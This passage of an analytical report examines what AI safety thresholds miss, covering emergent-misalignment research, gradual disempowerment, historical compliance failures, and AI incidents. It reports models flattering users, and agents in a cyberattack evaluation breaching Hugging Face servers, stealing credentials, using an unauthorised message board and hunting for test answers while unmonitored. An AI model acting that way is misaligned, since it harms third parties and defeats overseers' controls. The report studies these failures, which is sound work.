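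Dubiński and colleagues warn that a model that passes its safety evaluations in this state creates "false confidence". They also stress that the remedies help somewhat, often making misalignment rarer even when the cue is present, and that their experiments were small and artificial. Anthropic's heading for misaligned systems is broad enough to include this danger, but a tester working under it would still have to guess that the cue was fish.

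### Competing explanations

If researchers knew why narrow training has such broad effects, testers could work out where to look for them. Wang and colleagues attribute the effects to personas. A model learns from its original training text how different kinds of characters speak, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. To test this, they searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that had grown stronger after fine-tuning and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

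Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such patterns in a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. This is good evidence that the patterns can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that misalignment from fine-tuning always arises through them.

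Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference, so they argue that fine-tuning does something other than switch personas. Rewriting the training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

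The −0.73 correlation probably overstates the support for the theory a little. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. The scores also came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6. But the result fits the fish recipes well, since a question about a fishing trip is presumably closer to them than one about a road trip. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's internal activity could be used to predict which questions it would answer badly after fine-tuning.

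Some apparent discoveries have been artefacts. Rao and colleagues seemed to cure a misaligned model with only 40 examples of safe financial advice, until they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared. They studied only one model, but other researchers may have overlooked similar flaws.

By late 2026, the cause was still an open question. Domingues and colleagues note that the rival theories make different predictions, but that each team has tested its own theory on different models and data. The answer affects how developers could detect the problem. If the persona account is right, they could monitor a few internal patterns without having to guess which test question would reveal it. Wang and colleagues found that monitoring the toxic persona sometimes revealed the problem before their ordinary tests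 did. If closeness to the training data matters most, developers would have to know which of their data was bad, which they rarely do when they haven't noticed the flaw.

### Harms that build up across society

Some proposed dangers would come from millions of ordinary uses of AI, so testing any one model's capabilities would not reveal them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a hostile AI system or any single transformative advance in AI. Companies and governments would hand over one task after another because AI did it better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer depended on people would, over time, stop serving them.

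Many uses of AI can together create a danger even if each one stays below a threshold. Suppose that human control over a society's decisions could be measured, and that each of 100 new uses of AI removed 1% of whatever control was left. A rule that banned any use removing more than 5% would permit all of them, but only about 37% of the original control would remain (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, accumulative risk, in which the effects of widespread automation add up to a catastrophe that no single AI system threatens to cause. In her version, AI leaves economic and political systems less able to withstand a shock, and they may then collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require a collapse, since institutions could go on working efficiently for purposes that no longer include human welfare. The two accounts would therefore require watching for different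 warning signs. They are not fully independent, because Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both co-wrote the multi-agent report.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for leaving out mechanisms. They assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. This assumption needs a defence, because AI progress depends on chip factories, power grids, investors and reasonably stable governments. If AI seriously damaged those systems, it might slow its own development. The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's collapse than against Kulveit's drift, in which the factories could keep running.

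A developer could object, more practically, that these harms are too vague for a threshold. Nobody can say what test score would show that a model was about to disempower humanity gradually. Such harms are also unlikely to meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, since they are slow, hard to measure and, at least early on, possible to remedy. The objection seems right about tests of individual models. The same model could be harmless in a society that used it sparingly but harmful in one that used it for everything, so testing the model alone could not distinguish the two cases.

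Changes in human influence could still be partly measured. Governments already collect figures on wages, employment and the share of national income that goes to workers, and they could count the official decisions that no person reviews. Anthropic's framework includes a measure of this sort. Part of its threshold for automated research depends on whether AI progress as a whole has doubled in pace, regardless of any one model's scores. Setting a threshold for human influence would be much harder than setting one for the pace of research, because people disagree about how much delegation to machines is too much.

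It is also unclear who would act on a danger that many developers cause together. When a model crosses its developer's biological threshold, the developer can add safeguards or stop. But if the share of income going to workers fell below some agreed level, no single developer would have caused the fall, and none could reverse it by withdrawing a model, because its customers would probably switch to a competitor's.

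## What happened in other fields when everything on the list was satisfied?

Nuclear engineers, drug regulators and bank supervisors have worked with fixed lists of requirements for decades, and each field has had a disaster that people now cite as a warning against trusting such lists. Many of these comparisons are loose. A true precedent for false reassurance from an unlisted hazard should pass four tests:

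- There was a fixed list of limits.
- The organisation met them.
- The harm came by a route that the list did not cover.
- Meeting the limits had reassured people, so they took less care.

The test about reassurance is the hardest to apply, because it concerns what people believed before the accident, and most of the evidence comes from inquiries held afterwards. None of the three best candidates clearly passes all four tests. Fukushima is a useful contrast, because the tsunami that caused the accident was a listed hazard.

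| Case | Fixed list? | Limits met? | Unlisted route? | Did compliance reassure people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Mostly | Partly: small leaks got little attention | Yes, according to the official inquiry |
| TGN1412 drug trial, 2006 | Yes | Yes, according to the regulator | Yes, though animal tests should have revealed the harm | Probably, but the evidence is indirect |
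| Northern Rock, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if funding was the main cause | Yes, to some extent |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes, for tsunamis | No for the tsunami, yes for the long power cut | Probably |

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and part of its core melted. The official inquiry was the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny.

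To get a licence for an American nuclear plant, an applicant had to show that the plant could withstand a set of specified accidents. One of the most serious was a large break in a cooling-water pipe. The commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concentrated on large breaks and given too little attention to small ones. It may have seemed safe to assume that a plant able to survive the largest leak could survive a smaller one.

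The accident began with a small leak from a relief valve, which opened correctly when the pressure rose but failed to close when it fell. Water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

Nobody had prepared the operators to recognise a leak this small. In a large break, the pressure and the water level would have fallen together. Here the pressure fell while the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the system under pressure, so the reactor seemed to have plenty of water when it was running short. The operators had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so when the emergency pumps started automatically, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the commission, the core would have escaped damage if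 they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that the training of the plant's operators met the NRC's standards, which the commission called "shallow". But the NRC proposed fining the company $155,000, the legal maximum, for safety violations at the plant. The NRC had also waived a required test of the filters in one building. The case is therefore weaker than the usual story, in which the plant did everything the regulator asked.

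Small leaks were also a known danger. WASH-1400, a large government study, had found in 1974 that leaks of about this size were much more likely than the large breaks that the licensing rules covered, and could have the same consequences. American plants had by then accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation, and the commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident "should have been expected during that period". The NRC had not systematically used the study when it reviewed plant designs.

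The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only 9% power, and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns. Neither the NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox passed the warning on to the plants.

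Specialists may have already described and measured a hazard that is not on the list. In this case, the information existed but did not change the licensing reviews, the training or the written instructions. A developer with the same problem would not solve it by hiring more people to imagine new dangers.

The evidence that compliance reassured people is stronger here than in the other cases. In the overview of its report, the commission described an industry in which people equated meeting the regulations with being safe. It also found that, during licensing, the plant's owner had argued that hydrogen would not build up to a significant level for weeks after a large break, and the NRC had agreed. Within ten hours of the small leak, enough hydrogen had formed to burn or explode inside the containment building, raising the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. The people managing the accident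 were not ready for it.

AI developers also write their frameworks around the most severe outcomes. The Three Mile Island accident suggests that preparing for these does not necessarily cover milder ones, which can look different and may depend more on people's judgement than on automatic equipment.

### The TGN1412 drug trial

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to adjust the immune system. Two other volunteers received a placebo and were unharmed. About an hour after the infusions, the six men began to suffer a cytokine storm, a flood of chemical signals from immune cells that triggers inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill. They survived, but Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) describes multiple organ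 failure and the amputation of fingers and toes. The Royal Statistical Society (2007), which set up its own expert group on the trial, noted that some of the effects were long-term.

TeGenero had tested the drug on monkeys and found that they tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Under American guidance at the time, a company would convert such a dose to its human equivalent, which for this species of monkey meant multiplying by about 0.32, and then divide by a safety factor of at least ten:

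50 × 0.32 ÷ 10 = 1.6 milligrams per kilogram

TeGenero chose a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, well within the rule. This was a sixteenth of what the calculation allowed and one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated.

The margin gave no protection because the drug could not harm the monkeys in the way it harmed people. T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals to become active, one from recognising their target and one through a surface receptor called CD28. TGN1412 attached to CD28 in a way that could activate the cell without the first signal. TeGenero hoped that this would multiply the T cells that calm the immune system. In people, it also activated a group of memory T cells that respond quickly when a past infection returns, and these released the cytokines. Researchers reported in 2010 that the corresponding cells in this species of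 monkey do not carry CD28. A higher dose in the monkeys would therefore have given the same reassuring result.

Laboratory tests on human cells could also mislead. An Expert Scientific Group led by Professor Gordon Duff investigated the trial for the British government. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that the investigators eventually recreated the reaction in the laboratory. Human immune cells reacted strongly when the antibody was fixed to a surface, as it might be to other cells in the body, but hardly at all when it floated freely in liquid.

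The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, suspended the trial and looked for simpler explanations, such as contamination or an overdose. It found neither, and concluded that the drug had an unpredicted biological effect. According to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, TeGenero called the side effects "unpredicted". The Duff group concluded that TeGenero and Parexel, the firm that ran the trial, had met the regulatory requirements.

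Independent researchers were more critical, arguing that TeGenero's preliminary work was incomplete and that the regulators had not received all of the animal data. Doctors had known since at least 1990 that another antibody that acts on T cells could cause cytokine release. So the general danger was familiar, but the official procedure did not show that this drug posed it.

This makes the case slightly different from one in which nobody tested for a hazard. The animal tests were meant to reveal many kinds of harmful reaction but missed this one. In AI, the closest equivalent might be a test that cannot bring out a dangerous ability because the test setting lacks something real users have. Such a test could miss a listed hazard as easily as an unlisted one. But TGN1412 is still a reasonable precedent for unlisted hazards, because the rule for choosing the dose did not require checking whether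 the monkeys' cells had the drug's target.

It is less certain how much the clean animal results led people to take less care. The staff gave the men their doses about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first man's reaction was clear. Anyone who seriously expected a violent reaction would have waited. But giving a first dose to a whole group was common in such trials, and the staff might have done the same after less reassuring tests.

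The Duff group recommended changing that practice. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* summarises the group's advice to dose one person first in higher-risk trials and wait long enough for a reaction to develop. The group also suggested that it may be better to test some drugs first on patients with the disease than on healthy people. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* also lists recommendations to share information better, dose more cautiously, and give regulators access to independent experts.

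The new approach to dosing starts from a different question. The old calculation began with the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals. The new one begins with the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any biological effect in people, which they call the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. For a drug like TGN1412, they can estimate it from the fraction of receptors that the drug would occupy:

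occupancy = C / (C + K)

C is the concentration of the drug in the blood, and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. Later estimates put occupancy at the men's dose at about 90%, so C was about nine times K. For 10% occupancy, C would have to be one-ninth of K, which is 81 times lower than it was. If concentration rises in proportion to dose, the starting dose would have been about 0.0012 milligrams per kilogram instead of 0.1.

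Companies can use this method without foreseeing a cytokine storm, but they need a good idea of what the drug binds to and how strongly. In 2007, the European Medicines Agency recommended the method for higher-risk drugs and advised companies to use the lowest dose when different calculations disagreed.

The revised list still had gaps. In January 2016, a trial of another drug in Rennes, France, killed one volunteer and injured several others. Dozens of earlier volunteers had taken the drug without serious injury, and the harm came when people took repeated, higher doses. The agency then expanded its guidance on doses after the first.

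### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that grew quickly on borrowed money. Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, calculates that its assets rose from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, an average of 23.2% a year. Deposits from ordinary savers grew much more slowly, so their share of its liabilities fell from 60% to 23%. The bank raised the rest of its funding by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from other banks and investors.

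The main limit for a bank was its capital ratio. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before the depositors lose anything. The Basel rules, which an international committee of bank supervisors had agreed, compared capital with the bank's assets after giving each type of asset a weight for its riskiness:

capital ratio = capital ÷ (weight₁ × asset₁ + weight₂ × asset₂ + …)

The original rules, Basel I, required a ratio of at least 8% and gave an ordinary home mortgage a weight of 50%. A bank with £100 of mortgages therefore counted them as £50 and needed £4 of capital. Basel II, which replaced Basel I, allowed some banks to calculate weights from their own models. If a bank's model gave its mortgages a weight of 15%, the bank would need only £1.20 of capital for the same £100.

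The formula doesn't account for where the bank got its money. Suppose two banks own identical mortgages and have the same amount of capital. One has borrowed from savers who rarely move their accounts, and the other from investors who can demand repayment next month. Their capital ratios are the same, although the second bank is in much greater danger if investors stop lending.

On August 9, 2007, the markets for short-term lending almost froze. The trigger was news that BNP Paribas, a French bank, had closed three funds that held American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Northern Rock had almost no subprime loans, but it borrowed from the same pool of lenders as institutions that did. It told the regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), about its difficulties on August 13. On September 14, after attempts to find a buyer failed, the Bank of England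 announced emergency support for Northern Rock.

Savers began to queue outside the branches only after that. They withdrew about £3 billion in three days, and the queues ended only after the government guaranteed deposits. Shin points out that the more important run had already happened out of sight, as investors declined to renew their loans. Between June and December, this kind of borrowing fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008, and the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) puts the projected net cost of supporting it at about £2 billion.

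Northern Rock had met its limits throughout. In a chapter for Bruni and Llewellyn's *The Failure of Northern Rock* (2009), the economist Marco Onado describes the bank's funding policy as "perfectly compliant" and says its capital was above the required level. According to Morris and Shin's *Financial Regulation in a System Context* (2008), the American investment bank Bear Stearns also "met the letter" of its capital requirements before it collapsed in March 2008.

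Economists disagree about whether Northern Rock failed because of a risk that the rules didn't cover. Onado thinks the basic problem was too little capital. By one measure, the bank's assets were 58 times its equity, and he argues that it stayed within the rules by exploiting the difference between total and risk-weighted assets. If he is right, the rules covered the right hazard but measured it badly, which is more like setting a capability threshold too high than leaving a hazard off the list.

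Shin gives more weight to the way lenders behave in a crisis, and his argument also explains why the high borrowing mattered. When a lender accepts a security as collateral, it lends slightly less than the security is worth, and the difference is called a haircut. With a haircut of 2%, a borrower needs £2 of its own money for every £100 of assets, so its assets can be at most 50 times its equity:

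maximum leverage = 1 ÷ haircut

If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 4%, the maximum leverage falls to 25. The borrower then has to raise new equity or sell half its assets, even if those assets are as good as before. Northern Rock did not borrow mainly in this way, but Shin thinks its lenders' demands had a similar effect. With equity of about £1.95 billion, a maximum of 25 would have allowed it only about £49 billion of assets, less than half of what it held. Most of its assets were long-term mortgages that it could not sell quickly.

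The two explanations are compatible, since more equity would have made investors less likely to leave, and steadier funding would have given the bank time to raise equity. But the capital formula would have produced the same result whether the bank's borrowing was due in ten days or ten years, and Onado himself reports that its borrowing due within three months exceeded its matching assets by more than £25 billion. Funding therefore seems a fair example of a risk the main limit left out. Britain had a separate liquidity standard for large retail banks, but it covered only about five working days of withdrawals.

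There is some direct evidence that good capital figures reassured people. In June 2007, about six weeks before the markets froze, the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own models under Basel II, partly because the bank's main measure of capital was a "healthy" 11.3% of risk-weighted assets. Because of the approval, the bank expected to have more capital than it needed, so in July it announced a 30.3% increase in its interim dividend, even though the capital limit it had satisfied did not measure its main danger.

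The regulator had also relaxed its oversight. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* recounts that about eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel judged that Northern Rock needed only the lightest level of supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. The article does not say how much the capital ratio influenced that decision.

Mayes, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, suggests that the work of introducing Basel II may have drawn attention away from basic principles. The parliamentary Treasury Committee's report *Banking Crisis* goes a little further and says the Basel capital rules "arguably" made things worse by distracting leading experts. Both sources offer these as opinions. They also describe distraction, which is different from reassurance. Experts who are busy with the listed hazards can neglect another one even if none of them believes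 the list is complete.

In the official inquiry into the bank's failure, members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee blamed the directors first, for a "reckless business model", and then the FSA, for systematically failing in its duty. Their report, the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (January 2008), does not make false reassurance the principal cause. The managers knew how they were funding the bank. They had bought some insurance against a loss of funding, but thought they didn't need more because they borrowed from many kinds of investor. They might have taken the same risk even without a capital rule.

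The rules may also have pushed the bank towards the danger. Low weights for mortgages made it attractive to add more mortgages than savers' deposits could pay for. An AI threshold could have a similar effect if a developer shifted its work to abilities that no threshold covered. TGN1412 was different because nobody gained by choosing a drug whose effects could not show up in monkeys.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee added two liquidity limits. One requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover its expected net outflows during 30 days of severe stress. The other requires it to have enough stable funding to meet its needs over a year. Shin and Morris had recommended liquidity requirements in 2008, along with a limit on total borrowing that ignored risk weights. The committee also adopted such a limit, requiring a bank's main capital to be at least 3% of its total exposures,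 which allows exposures of up to about 33 times that capital.

These additions address the way Northern Rock failed, but the list was still incomplete. On March 15, 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Customers kept withdrawing their money, and four days later the bank agreed to an emergency takeover by UBS.

### Why Fukushima is different

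On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

Tsunamis were a listed hazard at Fukushima. The plant's owner, TEPCO, assumed a maximum tsunami height of about 3 metres when the plant was licensed and had raised this to about 6 metres by 2009. The plant met this limit, with its main buildings 10 metres above the sea, but the limit was far too low.

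TEPCO had reason to suspect this, because in 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami might exceed 15 metres if a great earthquake struck farther south along the Japan Trench than the company had assumed. The company asked for more study instead of building new defences straight away. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament later called the accident man-made and criticised the closeness between the company and its regulators.

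When a limit is too low, the remedy is fairly clear, even if it is expensive. Engineers can look at older geological evidence, calculate a higher wave and build for it. An AI developer can similarly lower a capability threshold, but only for a hazard that is already listed.

Fukushima involved a hazard that the authorities had considered and left off the list, as well as a badly chosen limit. Under the Japanese safety guide, designers did not need to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect the power lines or the generators to be restored. If the plant had been ready for a long power cut, whatever the cause, the tsunami might have done much less damage. Regulators elsewhere later required portable pumps and generators for this reason.

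Whether Fukushima counts as a precedent depends on where the description starts. Someone who starts with the wave will see a limit set too low, while someone who starts with the loss of power will see a hazard that the authorities chose to omit. The same ambiguity could arise after an AI accident. If a model attacked a power grid with an unfamiliar method, critics could say that nobody had listed the method, and the developer could reply that it had listed cyberattack.

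### Does hindsight choose the cases?

These accidents prove that disaster can follow compliance, but they don't show how often it does. People remember them because they ended badly, and nobody holds an inquiry into a bank that met its capital ratio and stayed open, or a drug trial that harmed no one. Anyone who searches for disasters that followed compliance will find some, whether the limits fail once in ten cases or once in a million.

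Hindsight also affects how people read the earlier warnings. Baruch Fischhoff, who co-wrote the study of fault trees, found in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think it was more predictable than other people do. David Llewellyn writes in Bruni and Llewellyn's collection that the Northern Rock crisis was predictable and had to some extent been predicted, since the Bank of England had warned about banks' growing dependence on wholesale markets. But he adds that the predictions were not about Northern Rock in particular. *FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reports that the FSA's chairman told Parliament it was "nearly impossible" to predict the effects of the credit crunch, although he admitted a gap in the regulator's stress tests. Varma complains more generally in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* that anyone can criticise supervisors afterwards.

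To judge the supervisors fairly, one would have to count the warnings from the same years about dangers that never materialised. If the Bank of England had warned about fifty dangers in 2007 and one had materialised, it would be hard to blame the FSA for failing to pick it out. This objection is weaker for Three Mile Island, because the NRC had reasons to prioritise the warning before the accident. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks as more likely than large ones, and the incident at Davis-Besse had then provided an example of a small leak.

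A proper comparison group would contain organisations that faced the same limits at about the same time, including those that came to no harm. The figures for banks come closest to this. Onado cites an International Monetary Fund study of the ten largest listed banks in Europe and the United States, whose main capital ratios averaged between 7% and 9%, well above the 4% minimum. Yet some of the world's large banks soon needed rescuing and others did not. In a sample of major banks, the Fund also found that share prices had fallen further at banks with more total assets relative to capital. Meeting the official minimum was evidently a poor guide to which banks were in trouble.

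Shin reports that the median large British bank got 47.8% of its funding from sources other than ordinary savers by December 2007, while Northern Rock had reached 77% in June. The same gap in the rules was open to all the large British banks, and it allowed an unusually aggressive one to go much further than its competitors without breaking a rule. It did not make failure inevitable, since most of the banks did not suffer a run that year.

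For drug trials, there is at least a rough count. *London Drug Trial Catastrophe*, a critical article from the campaign group Institute of Science in Society (ISIS), puts the number of first-phase trials that the MHRA regulated at 350 a year. If TGN1412 was the only disaster of its kind in ten years, the rate would be one in 3,500. Because that estimate rests on a single event, standard statistical limits put the true rate anywhere from about one in 600 to one in 140,000. Many of those trials also involved familiar types of drug, so the rate for a drug as novel as TGN1412 could be much higher. Duff said that clinical trials in general "have an excellent safety record" and called for a closer look at the novel, higher-risk ones.

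AI developers have not released thousands of frontier models, and each release reaches far more people than the six who received TGN1412. A failure rate of one in 3,500 may be tolerable when a failure injures a handful of volunteers, but it would be harder to accept if a failure could kill thousands, the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework describes.

The limits in these cases also prevented harm, although this gets less attention. At Three Mile Island, the containment building and other barriers held almost all of the radioactive iodine. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies reached the environment, while about 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system alone. Licensing rules required the containment to withstand a large pipe break, so preparation for a listed accident helped contain one that regulators had neglected. Northern Rock's capital rules concerned losses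 on loans, and its mortgages still looked sound when the run began. Animal tests keep some dangerous drugs from reaching human volunteers.

Lists of limits are therefore compatible with good safety records, and four disasters do not show that AI developers would do better without thresholds. The cases better support the narrower claim that people running mature technologies, with official regulators and years of experience, have left hazards off their lists that someone nearby already understood. AI developers have had less time to learn what belongs on their lists. They may have the advantage of being able to change a framework faster than governments can change a banking treaty or a reactor, provided they notice that something is missing.

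A better study would begin with a complete set of accidents instead of the famous ones. American law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate civil aviation accidents, including many that never make the news. Researchers could take several years of its reports, hide the names of the best-known accidents from the coders, and apply the four tests to each one. From the reports alone, they could learn how often harm came from something not on the list and how often somebody had broken an existing rule. To learn how much protection the rules had given, they would also need the number of flights that met the same requirements and landed safely.

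## Has AI already caused harm that the thresholds did not cover?

AI systems have caused some harm that no capability threshold covered, though far less than the deaths and losses that the frameworks describe. Three cases are fairly well documented in public because the developers published their own accounts: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, the break-in at Hugging Face, and several intrusions that Anthropic found when it searched the records of its own tests.

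Thresholds can miss a harm for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Why the thresholds missed the harm | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had thought of the hazard | No one inside or outside the company had described it | A search for new hazards, or safeguards that don't depend on predicting them |
| The developer knew of the hazard but left it off the list | The company had discussed or studied it but set no threshold | A new threshold, or another test that can block a release |
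| The developer listed the hazard but looked for it in the wrong place | A threshold existed, but the harm arose at a stage or in a setting that the safeguards didn't cover | Wider use of the existing tests and safeguards |

If a developer lists a hazard but looks for it in the wrong place, the hazard is still listed, so the case supports the argument about false reassurance from unlisted hazards less than it may seem to.

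### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this behaviour could put people's mental health at risk and lead them to rely too heavily on the model for emotional support. It did not report any specific injury.

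OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting them to produce more answers that score well. This update combined several changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

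Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of its conversational behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tests whether potentially frontier models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did not say whether it had done so for this update, but those tests do not measure flattery.

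Expert testers had also talked to the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

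OpenAI knew about this hazard but had left it out of its tests. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

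A longer list of catastrophic hazards would probably not have helped. OpenAI had adopted version 2 of its framework nine days before the release, and flattery would have failed at least two of its criteria for including a hazard, since it was unlikely to kill thousands of people and OpenAI could reverse it. The persuasion category that OpenAI had just dropped would not have covered flattery either, because it concerned a model's ability to change people's minds, and this model agreed with them too readily.

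The case is a better test of the defence that a company's ordinary policies cover what its framework omits. Those policies failed before release but worked within days afterwards. OpenAI accepts that this will happen again, writing that it tests extensively for the frontier risks it knows about but that real use helps it notice subtler problems. Relying on use after release may be reasonable for a model that flatters people, but it would be a poor way to discover a hazard that could kill many people before anyone reacted.

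Real use can also involve many people very quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* cites 500 million weekly users. Suppose, for illustration, that an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 10,000 people would contain about one such case, which the average rating would hide. If all 500 million people used the update, it would seriously harm 50,000 of them.

GPT-4o also provides some of the best evidence that good results can lead people to take less care. OpenAI's testers had doubts, but the company has said publicly that good scores outweighed them. Those scores came from user ratings and tests of general behaviour, not capability thresholds, so the case doesn't show that a clean result under a threshold framework has the same effect.

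### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. They broke in on July 11 and extended their access over the next two days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20.

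The agents were looking for answers to the test. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Cybersecurity was one of the three hazards on OpenAI's list, and this harm came from the company's effort to measure that hazard. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. Safeguards that OpenAI already used in its products would therefore probably have helped.

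Version 2 of the framework, which was in force at the time, does not appear to have required OpenAI to add safeguards to this test. The rule for High models did not apply because the research model that led the attack was not intended for release, and OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical until Astra in September.

OpenAI's risk framework gave less weight to the danger that a model might undermine the controls around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework listed bypassing safety mechanisms only as a Research Category, so that risk had no threshold.

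But OpenAI had thought of it, as the warning about sandboxing in its cybersecurity threat model shows. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the company for prominently including the risk from misaligned models used internally, but raised concerns about how high the thresholds were, especially the one for cybersecurity. In May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI defined loss of control in its legal framework to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user".

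The incident therefore mainly involved a hazard that OpenAI had listed. The company was preparing for what a model might do after release or if an attacker used it, but the harm came from the company's own test. The incident also involved a known hazard that had no threshold, because the models had to undermine OpenAI's controls before they could attack anyone else.

### Where OpenAI was watching

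OpenAI had put a lot of work into monitoring, concentrating on frontier models used inside the company and on its most advanced training runs. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools, and it did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack.

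This ranking was in effect a second short list, this time of places to monitor rather than hazards to test for. A cybersecurity evaluation also combines strong abilities with tools, but OpenAI may have ranked it lower because it expected the test environment to keep the models away from real systems. If so, the decision not to monitor the evaluation relied on that isolation, which failed while nobody was monitoring.

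Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert at a point in the recording more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than the original event because OpenAI had already studied the incident. Still, the result suggests that the company could have caught the attack without a new kind of threshold.

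People inside OpenAI had noticed warning signs. In late May, a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives about inadequate monitoring of models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

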